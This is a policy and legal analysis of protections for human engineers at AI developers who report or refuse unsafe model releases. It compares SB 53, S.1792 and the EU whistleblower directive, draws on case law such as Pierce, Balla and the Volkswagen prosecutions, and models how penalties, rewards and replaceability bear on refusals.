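SB 53, S.1792 and the EU directive would all help an engineer who loses her job prove that it was retaliation. Under SB 53 and S.1792, she has to show only that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The EU directive goes further and presumes retaliation once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm. S.1792 would also give her back her job and twice her lost pay, and would override any agreement to arbitrate the dispute privately. It does not expressly mention equity or visas, which give AI companies much of their power over staff.

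These remedies apply after the retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues worry about the researcher who is still deciding whether to speak and does not know that her confidentiality agreement is unenforceable. SB 53 handles this better than S.1792 because it forbids developers to impose contracts that would prevent covered employees from making protected reports. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

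No such protection makes the recipient act on a warning. According to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, recounted by Lau and colleagues, OpenAI employees warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. A law can protect employees from being fired for such warnings without stopping the releases.

### The federal proposals in December 2026

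S.1792 had not become law by the start of December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

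In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate had still not begun floor consideration in early November, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

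The House had passed its own version, so the amendment's best remaining chance was the compromise text the two chambers were negotiating. On 1 December, members were still trying to add provisions to the final bill, especially limits on chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Great American AI Act draft was further from passage. It came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsored the House companion to S.1792, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The two also wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was revising in November. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and Politico reported that she might proceed without him. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

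The draft's whistleblower section differs from S.1792 in what it covers. It defines an "AI violation" as only a violation of federal law or related rules, which leaves out dangers. However, it also protects "protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service statute. Those paragraphs protect government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. The draft might therefore protect private engineers who do the same. But a court could also read the reference narrowly, because the section mainly concerns giving information to officials and managers, and the rules it borrows were meant for government workers.

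### Refusing an unlawful order

S.1792 protects people who provide information or assist an investigation, but it has no clause protecting those who refuse to carry out an unlawful order. Gitau and colleagues identified this gap in a July 2026 analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees at frontier AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). They propose to protect an engineer for "refusing to obey any directive that such a covered person reasonably believes would require" her to violate federal law or a state law related to AI.

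An engineer who refuses a task usually explains why, and under S.1792 the explanation might count as information given to a supervisor. If she told her manager, "I won't launch this because it failed the test," that statement might be protected. The company would reply that it fired her for not doing the work. If it could show that it fires anyone who disobeys a direct order, it might well meet its burden of proof.

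The proposed text follows the civil service statute, whose history shows how closely courts read such clauses. Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, refused an order to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor because he thought a federal procurement regulation forbade it. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against him because the statute protected only refusals to break a "law", which the court took to mean a statute and not a regulation. Congress extended the protection to rules and regulations the following year. Gitau and colleagues include both in their text, and protect an engineer whose belief is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

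California already gives AI engineers a right to refuse illegal work. Labor Code section 1102.5(c) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. It applies to every job, so it covers release engineers as well as safety researchers.

But an employee who refuses to take part in something has to be right that it is illegal. Section 1102.5(b) protects reports based on reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, while 1102.5(c), which covers refusals, has no such wording. In Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019), a California appeals court overturned a verdict for an environmental health official because he had not shown that what he refused to do would have been illegal. An engineer with an honest but mistaken reading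 of SB 53 could therefore be protected when she reports the supposed violation, yet lose her job for refusing to take part in it. It may be sensible to put this risk on the employee, since a mistaken refusal stops lawful work, but doing so discourages refusals when the law is new and its meaning is uncertain.

Under federal law (42 U.S.C. 5851), an employer may not punish a nuclear worker for refusing to engage in a practice that the nuclear safety statutes make unlawful, if the worker has told the employer about the alleged illegality. A protected refusal therefore includes a small internal report. Suppose a supervisor tells a technician to record a valve inspection that nobody performed. If she refuses without explaining why, she may have no protection. If she tells the supervisor that falsifying the record would be illegal, she can refuse, and the plant has a chance to correct the problem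 before anyone goes to a regulator.

Nuclear workers have also had some protection when they refuse work that they reasonably believe is unsafe. In Pensyl v. Catalytic (1984), the Secretary of Labor accepted this right but held that the protection ends once responsible managers have investigated the hazard, found the work safe and explained why. That limit makes sense when the worker fears for her own safety and a qualified manager can measure the radiation. It would suit an AI release less well, because the managers who explained why the release was safe might be the ones who wanted it.

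A right to refuse illegal work protects workers more in the nuclear industry than in AI because so much unsafe conduct in the nuclear industry is illegal. Regulators and plant licences specify how a company must inspect equipment, keep records and train staff, so a nuclear worker who sees a dangerous shortcut can often name the rule it breaks, while an AI engineer has far fewer rules to cite.

### The doctor who would not test the drug

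Under the rule of employment at will, employers in the United States can usually dismiss an employee for any reason or none. (Most European countries require a reason, although disobeying a lawful order may be one.) American courts have made exceptions, and Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (New Jersey Supreme Court, 1980) is a leading case on whether they protect employees who act on professional conscience.

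Grace Pierce directed medical research at Ortho. In 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a diarrhoea treatment, for infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The whole team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable, although an alternative would take at least three months to develop. Under pressure from management, the others then agreed to continue with the original formula.

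Pierce refused because she thought it wrong to give the drug to children and old people while the safety of saccharin was in dispute, and she said that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project. She believed that she had been demoted, so she resigned and sued as if the company had dismissed her.

The court accepted that an employee can sue if her employer dismisses her in violation of "a clear mandate of public policy", which can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and, in some cases, a professional code of ethics. This part of the decision helped later employees. But the court decided, with one justice dissenting, that Pierce could point to no such mandate. Ortho was not asking her to break the law, and it could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed its plans. The Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid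 the research. The court wrote that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued.

The majority had a point, because scientists often disagree about risk, and a company could not plan research if each one had an enforceable right to work only on projects that met their own standard of safety. Pierce also wanted the law to protect her medical judgment against her employer's on a question that medicine had not settled, which goes further than protecting a refusal to follow an unlawful order.

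Yet part of the court's reasoning would not apply to an AI release. Pierce's refusal mattered less because a regulator would review the drug before any patient took it. An American AI developer generally needs no regulator's approval to release a model, so a release engineer may be the last person who could stop it. Her lawyer could argue that this makes her refusal more valuable to the public. But she would still have to find the clear mandate, and where there is no regulator, there are usually no regulations to supply one.

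The California case of Green v. Ralee Engineering (1998) shows how much a regulation can change the result. Richard Green, an aircraft parts inspector, lost his job after complaining to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let his lawsuit proceed because federal aviation safety regulations supplied the public policy he relied on. An engineer who sees a company release a model after a failed test is in a similar position, except that aviation had binding rules on inspecting parts. Green had complained rather than refused, but the court looked for a written source of public policy, as in Pierce.

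Professional codes have not supplied the missing protection. In Pierce, the New Jersey court left open the possibility that a code could support an employee's claim. But in Hitesman v. Bridgeway (2014) it ruled against a nurse who relied on the nursing profession's code of ethics, because the code gave no standard for judging the employer's infection control. General codes for computing professionals, which tell members to avoid harm, would probably meet the same objection.

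Legislatures can protect refusals of lawful but dangerous work. New Jersey has done so in part since 1986, by protecting employees who refuse to take part in anything they reasonably believe is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare. New York has gone further. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. An engineer at a developer's New York office therefore has a much stronger right to refuse than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

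New York's standard for refusals is close to the one that S.1792 would apply to reports. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose is narrower, because it would protect a refusal only if the engineer believed the order was unlawful. If Congress adopted S.1792 with their amendment, an employer could not fire an engineer for telling a regulator about a lawful but dangerous release, but could fire her for refusing to carry it out.

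### The release engineer's position

Suppose the release engineer works in California for a developer with revenue above $500 million. Her manager has told her to launch a model that failed its safety test because it can help users attack computer networks.

Neither SB 53 nor any other AI statute requires the engineer to refuse or report. The company has no incident to report yet, since only a test has failed. If she launches the model and someone uses it to shut down a hospital, the state may penalize the company, but it will not penalize her under SB 53.

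Her protection for reporting depends on her job. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk, which includes the evaluation engineer who ran the test but may not include a release engineer. Even the evaluation engineer might not be protected, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but this model helps human attackers. She would be safer reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, if she could find one, and the release engineer could report the same violation under section 1102.5(b). S.1792 would cover both women, and neither would have to find a violation if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

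The release engineer's right to refuse depends on the safety framework her employer wrote, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework commits the company to hold back any model that fails this test, launching it would violate a state statute, and section 1102.5(c) protects her refusal. If the framework only commits executives to consider the result, the launch is probably lawful, and that section would not protect her. The company can also change the framework, though it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. After the change, she may be refusing a lawful order.

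The Great American AI Act draft could remove even this basis for refusing. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and it defines development to include deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. Section 1102.5 should remain enforceable because it applies to all employers, but California might be unable to enforce SB 53's requirement to follow the framework. Her refusal would then have to rest on a federal rule.

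In the meantime, she takes less legal risk by reporting than by refusing. If she reasonably believes that the launch would violate the framework, she can tell the state Attorney General and then launch the model. The company may not punish her for the report, even if she has misread the framework, but it can fire her for a refusal based on the same misreading.

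## Dependence on one employer and the force of a personal penalty

Lawmakers could try to make the release engineer refuse by fining or imprisoning her if she launches the model. An old objection to penalties of this kind is that an employee's boss can threaten her with more than a court can. For AI engineers the argument runs as follows:

1. An engineer will refuse only if the penalty she expects for complying exceeds the loss she expects from refusing.
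2. Her employer controls most of that loss, because it pays her salary, often decides when she can sell her shares, and may sponsor her visa.
3. So a penalty of ordinary size will not make her refuse.

The conclusion depends on how the two amounts compare in practice.

### How large the penalty has to be

The first premise amounts to a condition for refusal:

p × S × (1 − i) > C

Here p is the chance that the authorities punish the engineer for complying, S is the penalty, i is the share of the penalty that her employer will pay (indemnification), and C is her expected loss from refusing.

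Suppose the release engineer owns $2 million in company equity and thinks that refusing would give her a 50 percent chance of losing it. Leaving her salary aside, her expected loss from refusing, C, is $1 million. If she thinks she has a 2 percent chance of being punished for not refusing, the part of the penalty she pays herself must exceed $50 million to outweigh that loss. If the company would reimburse 90 percent of the penalty, the law would have to set it above $500 million.

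If refusing would cost an engineer $1 million and the chance of punishment is 2 percent, a fine would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh that cost. Hardly any engineer could pay that much, and a fine beyond her means deters her no more than one that takes everything she owns. If she owns $4 million, her expected loss is at most 2 percent of that, or $80,000, however large the fine. Lawmakers would have to raise the chance of punishment above 25 percent before any fine could outweigh her cost of refusing.

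They could do this more easily for some duties than for others. If the law forbade anyone to launch a model without a signed evaluation report, prosecutors could tell from the company's records who started the launch and whether the report existed. The chance of punishment might then reach 50 percent, and a penalty a little above $2 million would be enough. If the law instead forbade her to launch a model she knew to be dangerous, prosecutors would have to prove what she knew, and they might never investigate a launch that happened to cause no harm.

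The first premise is also too simple, because people refuse for reasons other than money. Suppose the engineer would give up $900,000 rather than help release a model she thought dangerous. The expected penalty then has to cover only the remaining $100,000, which requires a penalty of $5 million if the chance of punishment is 2 percent. That is still a large fine, but a much smaller one would be enough for engineers who are already close to refusing. A legal duty might also lower C, because a manager may resent an engineer less for saying that she could be prosecuted than for saying that the launch is wrong. Nobody has measured either effect among AI engineers.

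### Who pays the penalty

A fine large enough to deter someone can lose that effect if the person is indemnified. Company directors, for example, almost never pay anything themselves, although outside directors of Enron and WorldCom did agree to pay substantial sums. *Rewarding Outside Directors* (Hamdani and Kraakman, 2006) describes two layers of protection for directors who supervise managers carelessly. First, courts seldom hold them liable. Second, when someone sues, Delaware law lets the company cover nearly all the costs unless a court finds fraud or similar intentional wrongdoing, and insurers and settlements take care of most of the rest.

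Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires an employer to indemnify an employee for losses she suffers by obeying its directions, even unlawful ones, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful. An engineer who launched a model without thinking about the law could therefore make her company cover her fine, while a colleague who had read the statute and launched anyway could not. A fine would then burden engineers least if they had avoided learning about their legal duties.

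Lawmakers can forbid indemnification. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials, bars a company from paying, directly or indirectly, a fine that a court imposes on an employee under the Act. A similar clause in an AI statute would set i at zero for the fine itself. The clause would be hard to enforce against a company that quietly gave the employee a generous bonus two years later, and it would leave the engineer with a fine she might be unable to pay.

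### Prison and the loss of a licence

An employer can pay a fine but cannot serve a prison sentence. Prison therefore enters the condition as a separate term, J, the sum whose loss the engineer would find as bad as the sentence:

p × (S × (1 − i) + J) > C

The employer can reduce J by supporting her family and rehiring her afterward, but it cannot eliminate it. J is also not limited by what she owns, because someone with no savings can still lose her liberty. If she would find three years in prison as bad as losing $50 million, a 2 percent chance of it is about enough to make her refuse, but if she would find it as bad as losing $5 million, the chance has to exceed 20 percent. However, prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious crimes they usually must also prove knowledge or intent, so a threat of prison tends to raise the penalty but lower the chance of receiving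 it.

An engineer who refuses risks her job with one company, but a doctor or lawyer who loses a licence cannot practise for any employer. For a professional with thirty years of earnings ahead, that loss may exceed any penalty a single employer could impose, and the employer can make up for it only by finding the person other work. AI engineers do not need a licence to work, so lawmakers would have to create one before they could use this otherwise effective threat.

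### Equity, share sales and visas

AI companies have unusual power over C because they pay so much in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it, or about $245,000 to $317,000, in shares. An engineer who stays for several years while the company's value rises can end up with shares worth several times her salary.

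Some of the shares will be unvested, meaning that she must stay employed until a set date to receive them, and she loses them if the company fires her. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared where AI was heading. He had been there four months, and no equity vested before six. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left with no Anthropic equity, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Most people who had resigned over safety before him had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. If engineers are reluctant to lose unvested shares, the most recent hires will find it hardest to refuse, and those with a vesting date just ahead may wait until it passes, by which time the launch they object to may have happened.

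An employee owns her vested shares but may not be able to sell them. OpenAI and Anthropic long had no public market for their shares, so staff depended on sales that the company organised. The company can use these sales to favour people who stay. OpenAI documents show that in at least two sales, former employees could sell at most $2 million of shares while current employees could sell $10 million, and former employees usually sold months later (Newsio, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that earlier sales also penalised people who had gone to competitors. OpenAI changed the rules in June 2024 to let current and former employees take part equally.

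The shares can be hard to sell even under equal rules. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, to start a company. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had ended. Ho had no dispute with OpenAI over safety. His case shows that an engineer can leave on ordinary terms and still have a large part of her wealth tied to her former employer's fortunes. She then has a reason not to damage the company even though it can no longer fire her.

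Daniel Kokotajlo's case is the clearest example of a developer using equity against a departing employee. He resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to a Vox report quoted by Futurism, the agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, which he thought was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

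Kokotajlo did not lose the money in the end. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But Kokotajlo had to decide before he knew this. C depends on what an employee expects, so a threat can deter her even if the company would never carry it out.

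Kokotajlo's choice was about speech, not about refusing a task, and he had already resigned. His case shows that an AI company was willing to put a former employee's vested equity at risk to get what it wanted. It does not show how often a company would do the same to an engineer who refused a task, and the 50 percent in the example above is an assumption. Employees may guess the odds from what happens to colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The company denied that her objections played any part and gave another reason, which she disputes. Her former colleagues cannot know who is right, and some may raise their estimate of C as a result.

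An engineer from abroad who refuses can also lose the right to live in the United States. The visas that AI companies commonly use, such as the H-1B, depend on an employer's sponsorship. A worker who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues point out that she may also lose years of progress toward permanent residence. A calculation based on pay omits these losses. But rival companies compete hard for experienced AI engineers, so some could find a new sponsor within days and persuade it to replace the shares they lost.

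Laws against retaliation lower C if courts enforce them, but only by the amount an engineer can expect to recover. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy that excludes equity might cover only 20 to 30 percent of her real loss. If she were certain to recover a quarter of it, the $1 million cost of refusing would fall to $750,000. At a 2 percent chance of punishment, the penalty would still have to exceed $37.5 million.

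### Lawyers with one client

Companies also employ lawyers, who had professional duties long before there were AI engineers. Henning, in *The New Corporate Gatekeeper*, observes that a company's in-house lawyer has only one client, and calls the position almost untenable when the government expects the lawyer to be independent of the managers. If a legal duty were enough to overcome dependence on one employer, company lawyers should be able to act independently of their managers.

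Their best-known duty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003 as Part 205 of its rules, is to report evidence of serious violations up the company's ranks. It is less demanding than it sounds. A junior lawyer can satisfy it by telling a supervising lawyer, who then takes over the duty, and it applies only when the evidence is so strong that a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably doubt that a violation was likely. In the condition, S may be large, because a lawyer who breaks the rule can lose the right to practise before the Commission. But p is close to zero, because investors cannot sue under the rule and the Commission has seldom, if ever, punished anyone for failing to report up.

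The rule does little about C. A lawyer whose company fires him for reporting may tell its board of directors about the firing, but this helps only if the board is willing to overrule the managers.

From 2003, General Motors had its own version of such a duty, a written policy requiring its lawyers to bring serious unresolved problems, including safety problems, to the general counsel. The company was selling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine at speed and disable the airbags. Kim, drawing on an investigation that GM's board commissioned, reports that the lawyers knew in 2005 that one model, the Chevrolet Cobalt, tended to stall while moving. By 2010 they understood that its airbags had failed in fatal crashes, and outside lawyers had warned that a jury might see the company's inaction as "egregious conduct". Yet no lawyer told the general counsel about a possible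 recall until December 2013. GM recalled 2.6 million vehicles the following year, and by October 2015 its compensation fund had attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

GM dismissed four of the lawyers. Anyone who had foreseen that would have had a good reason to speak, since company policy required them to tell the general counsel, and doing so probably carried far less risk than refusing an order. The usual explanation, that employees have too much to lose by acting, therefore fits the case poorly. Kim describes three other pressures on employed lawyers: to obey managers, to take the company's side and to go along with colleagues.

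In *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?*, Langevoort (2019) suggests that many professionals do not notice when a duty applies. His first example is Clark Clifford, an eminent Washington lawyer accused of helping a foreign bank deceive regulators, who said the facts made him look either venal or stupid. Langevoort thinks there may be a third possibility, that a person close to a client explains away the early warnings, gets used to them and sees the problem clearly only when it is too late to get out. He worries that this explanation is too kind, because some lawyers knowingly give in to temptation, and he doubts anyone can say how common each case is.

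If he is even partly right, a bigger penalty will fail with some engineers for a reason the condition leaves out. An engineer who has persuaded herself that a failed test was a fluke thinks p is zero, so she expects no penalty, however large it is. Langevoort accepts that draconian threats, or someone intervening at the moment of decision, might work, but warns that both cause other problems. A rule requiring a signed report before launch would at least interrupt her when she is making the decision.

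American courts have disagreed over whether a lawyer fired for obeying a professional duty can sue the employer. In Balla v. Gambro (1991), Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer at the Illinois distributor of a German company's kidney dialysis equipment. He advised the president to reject a shipment of dialysers that did not meet federal rules. The president agreed at first, but then decided to accept the shipment and sell it to customers who cared mainly about price. Balla said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale, and the company fired him. He reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized it.

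The Illinois Supreme Court refused to let Balla sue. Professional rules already required lawyers to reveal information that would prevent death or serious injury, so the majority thought the public was safe even if Balla had no remedy. It also thought it wrong to make a company pay for its lawyer's ethics. Justice Charles Freeman dissented, arguing that it was unrealistic to expect a lawyer to obey a duty simply because it existed when he could lose his livelihood by obeying it. Balla had obeyed, but the next lawyer would know what he lost by doing so.

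In General Dynamics v. Superior Court (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that an in-house lawyer can sue if the company dismissed him for following a mandatory ethical duty, provided that he can prove his case without revealing the client's protected secrets. Andrew Rose, who had been a lawyer at the defence company General Dynamics for 14 years, claimed that it fired him partly for warning that its pay practices might break federal law and for objecting to its failure to investigate the bugging of an office. The court stressed that a lawyer in a firm can give up one client and keep the others, while a company lawyer depends on one employer.

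An AI refusal duty would raise the same question. Under the reasoning in Balla, the duty itself would be a reason to deny the engineer a remedy, leaving C as high as before, whereas under General Dynamics it would entitle her to sue. A legislature that wants engineers to obey the duty should include a right to sue in the statute that creates it. The statute should also let the engineer show a court confidential test results under seal, since her whole case may rest on them.

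Kim would go further and reduce the managers' power over C. She proposed moving control of a company's legal department to a committee of independent directors and limiting the shares that in-house lawyers may receive as pay. She did not expect anyone to adopt this soon, although the financial industry has widely adopted a similar arrangement for chief compliance officers. At an AI company, it would prevent the executives who wanted a launch from deciding the pay or promotion of the people testing the model. It suits evaluation engineers, who work in small, separate teams, better than release engineers, who work under the product managers.

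### James Liang and Andrew Siemaszko

Courts sometimes punish engineers for what they did at work. James Liang joined Volkswagen in 1983 and was on the team that developed a diesel engine for the American market. When the engineers found that it could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides as designed, they wrote software that detected an official test and turned the emission controls up only during the test. Liang later moved to California and helped mislead regulators about the cars. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors, who asked for three years in prison and a fine of $20,000. In August 2017 the judge sentenced him to 40 months and fined him $200,000.

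Liang's sentence was severe enough to frighten other engineers, but it came about eleven years after work on the software began. Volkswagen needed someone to write that software, so Liang and his colleagues could have obstructed the fraud by refusing. But they could not decide whether the company would sell diesels in America or how much it would spend on cleaner exhaust systems.

The people who could decide those things fared differently. Oliver Schmidt, a German manager who had run Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, was sentenced to seven years in prison. US prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, who denies wrongdoing, but he stayed in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union. In 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two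 of them to prison. So people above Liang's level were eventually punished, though slowly, and the former chief executive was not among them.

Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, had less power than Liang. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted plants of Davis-Besse's type to check their reactors for cracks by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the Commission to let it run until February 2002, partly by overstating how well its staff had inspected the top of the reactor. That March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

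FirstEnergy dismissed Siemaszko, and the Commission banned him from the industry for five years. A jury convicted him in 2008 of concealing facts and making false statements, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. Prosecutors also charged an engineering manager, whom a jury convicted, and a contractor, whom it acquitted, but no senior executive. The company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called Siemaszko a scapegoat, saying that managers had overruled his push for a proper cleaning of the reactor, though the jury found that he had helped to deceive the regulator.

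Siemaszko could have refused to sign false statements, but he had no power to shut down the plant. His conviction was a useful warning to engineers not to lie to regulators, but it gave the executives who wanted the delay little reason to behave differently next time.

Both men were convicted of deception, not simply of carrying out dangerous work. An AI engineer who launches a model openly, after honestly recording its failed test, has much less to fear from these precedents. Even the prospect of Liang's sentence might not deter her if detection were unlikely. If she considered 40 months in prison as bad as losing $3 million, she would give up $1 million to avoid that risk only if she thought the chance of prison was greater than one in three.

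### What harsher liability would cost

A legislature could respond by making the penalties much harsher, but C differs greatly among engineers, and a statute has to set one penalty for all of them. If engineers considered a sentence as bad as losing $50 million, a senior engineer with $1 million at stake would refuse when she thought the chance of punishment was above 2 percent. A new employee with $50,000 at stake would refuse at anything above 0.1 percent. A penalty that has little effect on the senior engineer would therefore make the new employee refuse almost every launch that a prosecutor might one day question.

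A harsh personal penalty would lead engineers to block many safe launches, because an engineer is punished if she is wrong to go ahead but gains little if a useful model reaches the public on time. Assaf Hamdani's 2003 article *Gatekeeper Liability* describes the equivalent problem for outside professionals. If they cannot tell guilty clients from innocent ones, they will charge all of them more to cover the risk or refuse to serve some of them, so honest clients will face higher fees or lose the service because of the dishonest ones.

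Wages would rise too. An engineer who faces a 2 percent chance each year of a $2 million penalty that nobody else will pay expects to lose $40,000 a year, and will want at least that much more in salary. The company would then be paying for the liability, so penalizing it directly would achieve much the same with fewer trials, unless the company was too poor to pay or the harm was too well hidden. The extra cost would also be harder on a small developer or a university laboratory than on a company that already pays its engineers half a million dollars.

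A personal penalty meant to produce more refusals could leave a company with fewer engineers who would ever refuse. The most careful engineers are the most likely to read the statute, notice what could go wrong and imagine a jury judging them in hindsight. They may not accept that risk at any salary, and they can take jobs in another field. Their replacements may care less about the risk or own too little for a fine to hurt.

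Hamdani and Kraakman give this kind of worry as the usual reason the law is lenient with directors. Courts hold auditors liable for negligence more readily because auditors follow an explicit method that a judge can check. A director's job is much vaguer, so if courts treated directors the same way, judges would often make mistakes, and capable people would decline to serve or become too cautious. Testing AI models is currently closer to a director's work than to an auditor's, because experts still disagree about what a thorough test involves. Clearer testing standards would make liability fairer and more effective.

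### Paying people to refuse

Hamdani and Kraakman propose rewarding directors instead of punishing them. They argue that a well-designed reward could give directors the same reason to be vigilant as liability for negligence, at a much lower cost. If the authorities make a mistake, a careful director misses a bonus instead of facing ruin, so good people have no reason to avoid the role. They think ordinary share-based pay does not make directors vigilant and may even discourage them from looking closely, because what they find could lower the share price. Engineers at AI companies have the same reason not to look, because so much of their pay is in equity.

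For an engineer, a reward of size R that she has a chance r of receiving changes the condition to:

p × S × (1 − i) + r × R > C

If there were no penalty, and an engineer had a 20 percent chance that an independent body would later agree with her refusal, a reward above $5 million would outweigh the $1 million cost of refusing. A levy on AI developers could fund a reward that large, whereas no engineer could pay a $50 million fine. A company could still try to outbid the reward by promising a bonus for launching on time, which would raise the cost of refusing (C), so lawmakers would have to restrict such bonuses.

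Cunningham (2007) adds in *Beyond Liability* that liability makes professionals avoid useful tasks. Auditors long resisted any responsibility for detecting fraud because showing that they could detect it would expose them to lawsuits when they missed it. Safety researchers might avoid designing a new test for the same reason if the law punished those who knew of a danger, whereas a reward would give them a reason to run it.

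It is hard to decide when to pay a reward. Cunningham summarises three schemes that Hamdani and Kraakman suggest. In the most ambitious, a director could sue for a reward after an event such as the discovery of false accounts, by proving that he had done his job carefully. Another would reward directors who resign in certain circumstances, and the third would let the board pay bonuses for leadership. The lawsuit scheme suits engineers badly because it applies only after a wrong has been discovered. If an engineer's refusal succeeds, the company does not launch the model, nobody gets hurt, and there may never be proof that the engineer was right. An engineer who wanted the money might even do better by letting a small harm happen first.

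Existing rewards have a related limit, as they don't cover a refusal that prevents a violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, and a prevented violation produces no penalty to share. Henning notes that the programme also generally excludes a company's own lawyers when their information came from representing it. Lawmakers might hesitate for similar reasons to pay an evaluation engineer a bounty for finding a danger she is already paid to find.

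A more modest scheme would only compensate the engineer for her losses. Soon after a refusal, an independent panel could look at the test results and decide whether the refusal was reasonable, without waiting to see whether the model hurt anyone. If it was, a fund would replace her lost salary and equity. In the example, the fund would pay at most $2 million plus her salary, and an engineer who was confident of persuading the panel would have little to fear from refusing. An engineer who invented a danger would gain nothing, since the panel would reject her claim and she would bear the loss herself.

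## Replaceability and whether one refusal stops the work

A penalty or a compensation fund might persuade the release engineer to refuse, but her manager could then ask a colleague with the same access. Her refusal stops the launch only if the company cannot find a substitute. Replaceability, or how easily the company can get someone or something else to do the refused work, matters much less for a report, because one engineer can make it alone.

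### Six engineers with the same access

Suppose that n engineers can each launch the model, and that each would refuse with probability r, whatever the others do. The company needs only one who agrees, so refusals block the launch only if all n refuse. The probability of that is:

r^n

Suppose also that each engineer would report the failed test with probability q. The regulator hears nothing only if all of them stay silent, so the probability of at least one report is:

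1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose each engineer independently refuses with probability r = 0.7 and reports with probability q = 0.2, so that each is much more likely to refuse than to report. On a team of six, the chance that all refuse and block the launch is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent, while the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74 percent. The gap widens as the team grows beyond six.

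| Engineers who can launch the model | Chance that all refuse | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 49% | 36% |
| 6 | 12% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 99% |

A report stops the launch only if the recipient acts on it in time. If the regulator acts in time half the time, the 74 percent chance of stopping the launch falls to 37 percent. Reporting is still more likely than refusal to stop the launch if the regulator acts in time in more than about 16 percent of cases. Even that rate may be optimistic in the United States, where few officials have a clear power to stop a release.

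A required sign-off would change the first calculation. The law would forbid the next step until a named, qualified person approved it. The company could not go around that engineer, so the chance of blocking the launch would rise from 12 percent to 70 percent, the chance that she refuses. Reporting would match that only if the regulator acted about 95 percent of the time. But the law would have to name one person, because if any of the six could sign, the company would again need only one willing engineer.

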